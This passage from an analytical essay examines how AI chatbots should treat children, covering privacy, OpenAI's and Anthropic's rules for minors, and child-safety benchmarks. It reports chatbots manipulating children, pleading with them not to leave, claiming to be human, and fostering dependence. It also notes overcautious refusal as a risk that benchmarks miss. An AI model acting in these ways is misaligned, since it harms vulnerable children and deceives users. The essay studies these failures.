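Bagattini offers a way to judge such measures, based on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. On this account, people are free when nobody holds arbitrary power over them, even if others sometimes interfere in their lives. Interference with a child's choices must therefore be transparent, proportionate and open to challenge. A secret report to her mother fails the transparency requirement. Bagattini also holds that children need privacy to become autonomous, as well as to protect them from strangers. That seems right for a twelve-year-old who is working out why she has no friends and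 may not want every passing thought to reach her parents.

The Oxford proposal only partly meets this standard. If a younger patient asked the model to keep something from her parents, it would tell her to raise this with her pediatrician and would also alert the medical team. She would have seen a notice at the start that the pediatrician can read the conversation. Transparency in Bagattini's sense probably requires more, such as telling her at that moment that the model is alerting the team.

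Challenging a decision is harder for a child. Bagattini warns that having a child fill out a feedback form is no real check on power. Robyn would need a way to explain that an alarming line was a song lyric, and someone at the company would have to listen and correct the mistake. She might also ask the company to contact her aunt instead of her mother.

Zhao, in *Designing for children's autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence*, warns that designers can restrict children's development by assuming they have little agency, or overlook their vulnerability by assuming they have full capacity. Zhao recommends making help for adolescents "visible, voluntary, and configurable". An app could let Robyn decide on a calm afternoon whom she would want to hear from on a bad night. But a girl in real danger may turn down voluntary help, so some alerts would have to go out whether she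 agreed or not.

The experts interviewed by Yu and colleagues wanted other people involved only in a crisis, while parents also wanted notifications about topics such as sex, drugs and bullying. The experts' position fits Bagattini's requirement of proportionality better. But the main study included just 13 experts and eight parents, and their opinions can't show which policy would keep more children safe. Young people had supplied the conversations, but the researchers didn't interview them about what they would want. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that adolescents should have a meaningful part in decisions about how these systems work.

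Medicine gives older adolescents a good deal of privacy, and rules for AI systems based on medical assent should do the same. The American Academy of Pediatrics encourages doctors to seek a seventeen-year-old's own consent in most cases when she asks for contraceptive pills, and to get her agreement before involving her parents. If a chatbot reported every mention of sex to her parents, she would have less privacy with it than with her doctor.

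## Developers' rules for users under eighteen

OpenAI gives teenagers some of the privacy they get in medical care. Parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can't read the teenager's conversations, and they receive alerts only in a narrow set of high-risk situations, according to Elgan's *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026). AI companies have written many rules for minors since 2025, some of them after lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. The companies differ in how far they trust a model to behave well with a child. OpenAI gives its models a separate set of rules for teenagers, Anthropic leaves more to its model's judgment, and Character.AI no longer offers minors open-ended chat.

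### OpenAI's under-18 principles

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025) groups them under four commitments: ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and set clear expectations. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

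Many of the detailed rules require ChatGPT to take extra care with self-harm, graphic content, drugs, dangerous activities, body image and disordered eating. Others govern how it relates to the user. Knutsson (2025), in *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain*, lists immersive romantic role-play and first-person intimacy among the things ChatGPT must avoid with teenagers. It also shouldn't give them advice on hiding risky behavior from caregivers. These limits still apply when a user presents the request as fiction. That would have mattered in Sewell Setzer's case, because his conversations with Daenerys were fiction from the start.

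In August 2026 OpenAI launched a separate version of the product, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), and extended the principles. ChatGPT should now avoid all romantic language with users under 18, and it should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. This rules out much of the relational style in Kim and colleagues' experiment, such as the chatbot telling a student that it cares about them and is proud of them, but still allows warmth that doesn't claim a feeling.

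The teen version also reminds users to take breaks and identifies ChatGPT as AI throughout. Parents can set hours when it is unavailable. To do so, they must first link their account to the teenager's, which requires the teenager's permission, according to an October 2025 guide from OpenAI. This gives the teenager a say, much as assent does, although a parent can presumably still take away the phone if the teenager refuses. Teenagers currently see no advertisements, according to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*. That removes one commercial reason to keep them talking, but teenagers who keep using ChatGPT may still become paying customers later.

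### The October 2026 reorganization

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values for its models: staying faithful to what people intend, doing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, strengthening people's agency, and taking care over those their work affects. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company dropped most of its detailed style guidance and added a default of supporting people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The summary mentions no change to the rules for minors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The under-18 principles therefore probably still apply, especially since OpenAI had built a product on them only ten weeks earlier.

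Mowshowitz also found the Spec's "red lines" unchanged. In the October version (OpenAI, 2025), one of them commits the company not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. That wording fits a propaganda campaign better than a chatbot that pleads with one girl at bedtime. For teenagers, the rule against encouraging dependence is more useful because it describes what such a chatbot does.

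The new Spec also warns against paternalism. As Mowshowitz quotes it, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. The model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but should leave the decision to the user. With teenagers, by contrast, Knutsson reports that ChatGPT should put protection ahead of autonomy when safety risks appear. Grill's view that interference is justified more often with young people can reconcile the two standards. But a general instruction to put safety first is cruder than the weighing Grill recommends, and could lead a cautious model to give evasive answers to a sixteen-year-old who wants to understand her own medication.

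### Guessing a user's age

These rules help only if OpenAI knows who is under 18. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced a system that estimates this from a user's account, which OpenAI began introducing in January 2026. The estimate is based on how long the account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how they use ChatGPT over time, and any age they have given, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety*. OpenAI's stated policy is to apply the teen rules when the estimate is uncertain and let adults prove their age.

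That default inconveniences adults, who can correct a mistake, rather than putting children at risk. It won't catch every child. If a boy borrowed his father's account, for example, the system would have years of evidence that the account belongs to an adult. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) also warns that age prediction and the automated protections still have limits.

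Robyn, the twelve-year-old who wrote to a chatbot at midnight, is too young for ChatGPT under its terms. If the system estimated that she was under 18, it would place her in the teen version, where the rules against romance and dependence would protect her. But OpenAI wrote the principles for people aged 13 to 17, so she would get explanations and freedoms designed for someone older.

### Anthropic's constitution

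Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be at least 18. It lets other companies build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards, so Claude may talk with children. In December 2025 the company said it reviews accounts whose users identify themselves as minors and closes those it confirms belong to minors. This enforces the age limit, but a lonely fifteen-year-old who truthfully gives her age may lose her account and the conversation.

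In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how Claude should behave. Under it, Claude should not influence people through techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. It may appeal to someone's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds, as a rule of thumb, that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

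These lines draw on several accounts of manipulation, not all of which work equally well for children. It is hard to say what would bypass a six-year-old's rational agency, for the same reasons that the bypassing-reason view has problems generally. The disclosure test is also weaker for a child that young, because she might happily accept a trick that has been disclosed to her. The requirement that emotional appeals be accurate and relevant works at any age, and would rule out, for example, a talking bear's claim that it will cry all night.

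The constitution's short passage on minors says Claude should treat a user as an adult member of the public unless there are signs otherwise. If explicit or implicit signs suggest a minor, Claude should lean toward age-appropriate replies, but it shouldn't assume that someone is young on inconclusive evidence. Anthropic does not list what counts as age-appropriate, so Claude has to work that out.

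### Character.AI and Meta

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it capped their chats at two hours a day and gradually lowered the cap, which gave users attached to the characters a few weeks to adjust. Minors could still make videos and stories with characters. The company also introduced its own age-estimation model alongside third-party age checks.

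This limit applies to open-ended chat on any subject. It prevents a character from declaring love or resisting a goodbye in such chats, and nobody has to monitor the wording. It also blocks harmless chats, and its effectiveness depends on how well the company can tell who is under 18.

Meta's rules changed after Reuters obtained its internal document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, in August 2025. The document, which the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved, allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children but prohibited them from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said that the examples involving children were mistakes and had been removed.

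The standards restricted certain descriptions but didn't address how a romantic conversation might affect a child who believed in it. Deleting the passages on romance corrected the most obvious fault, but didn't by itself stop a character like "Big sis Billie" from telling a fifteen-year-old that it was a real woman.

As an interim measure, Meta said it would train its models to avoid sexual flirtation with minors and descriptions of self-harm, and would block minors from user-made chatbots designed for sexual role-play (summarized in *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*). In October 2025 it announced controls that would let parents turn off private chats with AI characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until it had built a new version, but would still let them use its general assistant.

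### Topics and ways of influencing

OpenAI and Anthropic describe how a model should behave in far more detail than the other two companies, which mostly control who can use a product. The table therefore compares OpenAI's rules for users under 18 with those in Anthropic's constitution.

| Subject | OpenAI, users under 18 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Identifies itself as AI; no claim to be human or sentient, and no implied feelings | Never denies being an AI to someone who sincerely asks |
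| Pressure | No encouragement of emotional dependence | No false urgency, threats or exploiting of emotions against a user's interests |
| Response to refusal or a goodbye | Nothing specific announced; reminders encourage breaks | Nothing specific; Claude should respect people's choices and not try to maximize engagement |
| Secrecy from parents | No advice that helps a teenager hide risky behavior | Nothing specific |
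| Romantic role-play | Prohibited, including in fiction | Left to judgment about age, apart from an absolute ban on child sexual abuse material |
| Uncertain age | Teen rules by default | Adult by default, unless there are signs of a minor |

The different defaults partly reflect the companies' different customers, since Anthropic's own app is for adults and OpenAI invites teenagers in.

Restrictions on self-harm, drugs and graphic content keep certain topics from a child but have little to do with manipulation, because a model can refuse every question about drugs and still beg the child not to log off. The rules on dependence, implied feelings and secrecy restrict ways of influencing a child, whatever the topic. The ban on romance does both, because romance is a topic and also a powerful means of keeping a lonely teenager attached.

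The largest gap between developers' rules and the rules drawn from assent concerns refusal. A general rule against encouraging dependence should cover a model that says "Please don't go", but it might not cover one that asks another friendly question each time a boy tries to leave. A rule that the model must accept a goodbye at once would be easy to write and test.

### Testing for harmful answers

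Jiao, Murali and colleagues (2025) built *Safe-Child-LLM*, one of the first tests of how language models respond to children. They rewrote 200 adversarial prompts from existing collections as things that a child aged 7 to 12 or an adolescent aged 13 to 17 might ask, on topics ranging from pranks on classmates to violence and self-harm. They tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, LLaMA, DeepSeek, Grok, Vicuna and Mistral.

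Human annotators labeled whether each response was harmful and placed it on a scale from 0 to 5 that distinguishes kinds of refusal and compliance. The team used this scale because a child who gets a vague "I can't assist you with that" may keep asking, while a clear warning of danger may stop her. They found weak refusals and partial compliance with harmful requests, especially in emotionally charged conversations. Newer models have since replaced those they tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.

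Safe-Child-LLM measures harmful content but barely covers manipulation. In each of its 200 prompts, a child asks for something she shouldn't have, and a good model declines. A model could do well on all of them and still flatter or guilt-trip the child.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a test with 500 prompts in twelve areas of risk. In four areas, the user is a child, who may treat the AI as a person, depend on it emotionally, use it in place of a therapist or show signs of serious mental illness. In the other eight, someone wants help to harm a child, for instance with a message to win the child's trust or move them to an unmonitored platform.

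A language model generated the prompts, and specialists checked them. A clinical psychologist who reviewed prompts rated 73% of them very realistic. Thirty parents judged whether responses were acceptable, and their verdicts and the psychologist's helped calibrate the three language models that do the grading. When a second parent judged 30 of the prompts again, the two parents agreed 78% of the time.

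Seven leading models failed on between 2% and 58% of CAREBench's prompts. This range suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal, since the best model shows that a low rate is achievable. The rate measures how often a model responds unacceptably, but not how bad those responses are. CAREBench also doesn't penalize a model for refusing too much, so a chatbot that refused to talk to lonely children and only gave them a helpline number might score well. One of the graders, GPT-5.4, is also one of the models whose responses the team shows, which is a reason to value the parents' and clinician's calibration.

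The areas on emotional dependency and on treating AI as human do concern ways of influencing a child. But the benchmark grades a response to a prompt in which the risk is already present, such as a girl writing that the chatbot is her only friend. It can detect a model that welcomes her dependence, but it isn't designed to detect one that creates dependence over several months or one that behaves well until she tries to leave. De Freitas and colleagues' audit of companion apps is still a better way to test how a chatbot responds to goodbyes, and researchers could repeat it with simulated children.

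OpenAI has begun publishing its own results for users under 18. They cover five topics: self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. Some of the company's most distinctive rules for teenagers instead concern dependence and implied feelings. Publishing results on those as well would show whether the August changes worked.

### Listening to the child

In an example from Egal and Taskin's *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), a girl asks a chatbot for help with her volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts, because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. The chatbot helps only with the volcano. Egal and Taskin use the example to argue that existing safety systems and tests overlook what a child discloses, a failure that tests for prohibited content can't reveal.

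One paper examined 174 categories of harm from 17 safety systems, benchmarks and policies, including Safe-Child-LLM and CAREBench. Of these, 104 described the model's output, 25 described the user's intent, and 30 were too vague to classify. Only 15 described the user's own condition or the effect on the user, and in ten of those the AI system was the source of the harm. None covered a child who reveals that another person is hurting her. Child abuse appeared often, but as material a model must not produce or a plan it must not assist.

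Egal and Taskin then wrote five short disclosures based on research into how children reveal abuse, which they often do indirectly and in pieces. In August 2026 they sent each disclosure to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, Perplexity, Grok, DeepSeek V4 and Copilot. None of the 30 responses reached the top level of their four-level scale, which required an open question that didn't suggest an answer, as a trained interviewer would ask. When a child reported the abuse of a friend and asked how to keep it secret, all six chatbots recognized the harm and refused to help hide it. When a child reported violence and then took it back, three still treated what she had said as significant and three accepted that it was nothing.

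Thirty responses are too few to establish how often each chatbot misses a disclosure, and the same two researchers wrote the probes and scored the answers. Their audit is stronger evidence because readers can check the published definitions. It supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests, which is that some systems consider the child's state, but mainly when the danger comes from the AI or the child herself.

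The study measures attention, not manipulation. Attention matters here because the third element of assent is the clinician's assessment of what is influencing a child's response. A chatbot that can't notice a child's fear of an adult can't make this assessment, and it may mistake the child's compliance for agreement.

Egal and Taskin explain why a detector could do harm, and they do not propose one. Children often say "my dad yelled at me," so a sensitive system would flag many ordinary families. The classifiers Egal and Taskin examined respond to a flag by blocking or refusing, which would silence the child. Notifying a parent could be dangerous if that parent is hurting the child. Detection also requires someone to inspect children's private conversations.

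### Judgment or fixed limits

Cases like the volcano homework support the developers' argument for judgment, since nobody could list in advance everything a frightened child might say. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover. Anthropic goes further and generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules. It worries that training Claude to always recommend professional help when emotions come up, even when this doesn't help the person, might teach Claude to care more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

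OpenAI defends memory with a related argument. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) writes that information from earlier conversations helps ChatGPT recognize worrying patterns and apply safeguards consistently. Sewell Setzer's last messages show why that could matter. But memory also makes a chatbot better at seeming like an old friend, and OpenAI benefits when users return.

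Critics doubt that you can tell much about a product from its maker's written intentions. Knutsson notes that earlier versions of the Spec already prohibited excessive agreeableness, but models still mirrored distressed users. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. A parent can check whether a chatbot is available to a twelve-year-old far more easily than whether it used good judgment in a late-night conversation. By November 2025, senators were proposing to ban chatbots for minors, as Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025) reported.

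Elgan makes a different criticism. He regards the teen version as an admission that OpenAI knows which features do harm and can switch them off, but leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. This argument is too hasty about features that adults knowingly want, such as flirtatious stories. But it is a fair challenge to practices that serve no user, such as chatbots claiming to be human. A rule against that would have helped Bue Wongbandue as much as any teenager.

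The developers concede part of the critics' case. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI explained that a model could in theory work out some answers from general principles, but explicit defaults make its behavior more predictable. Anthropic accepts firm rules where mistakes would have severe consequences or where a model's judgment may not be reliable enough. Both conditions seem to hold when a chatbot talks to a child whose age it is guessing. Mowshowitz's complaint about the new Spec adds to the concern about judgment, since he finds that many of its added examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

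Fixed limits make most sense for chatbot behavior that children almost never need, such as claiming to have feelings or pleading with a child to stay. A total ban on chatbots would also take away homework help and, for the girl with the sore arm, possibly the first listener she has tried. A rule about secrecy needs careful wording. If it forbade a chatbot to help a child keep anything from the adults at home, the chatbot couldn't tell the girl how to call a helpline without her mother's boyfriend finding out. OpenAI's rule covers only advice on hiding risky behavior, so it doesn't prohibit this help.
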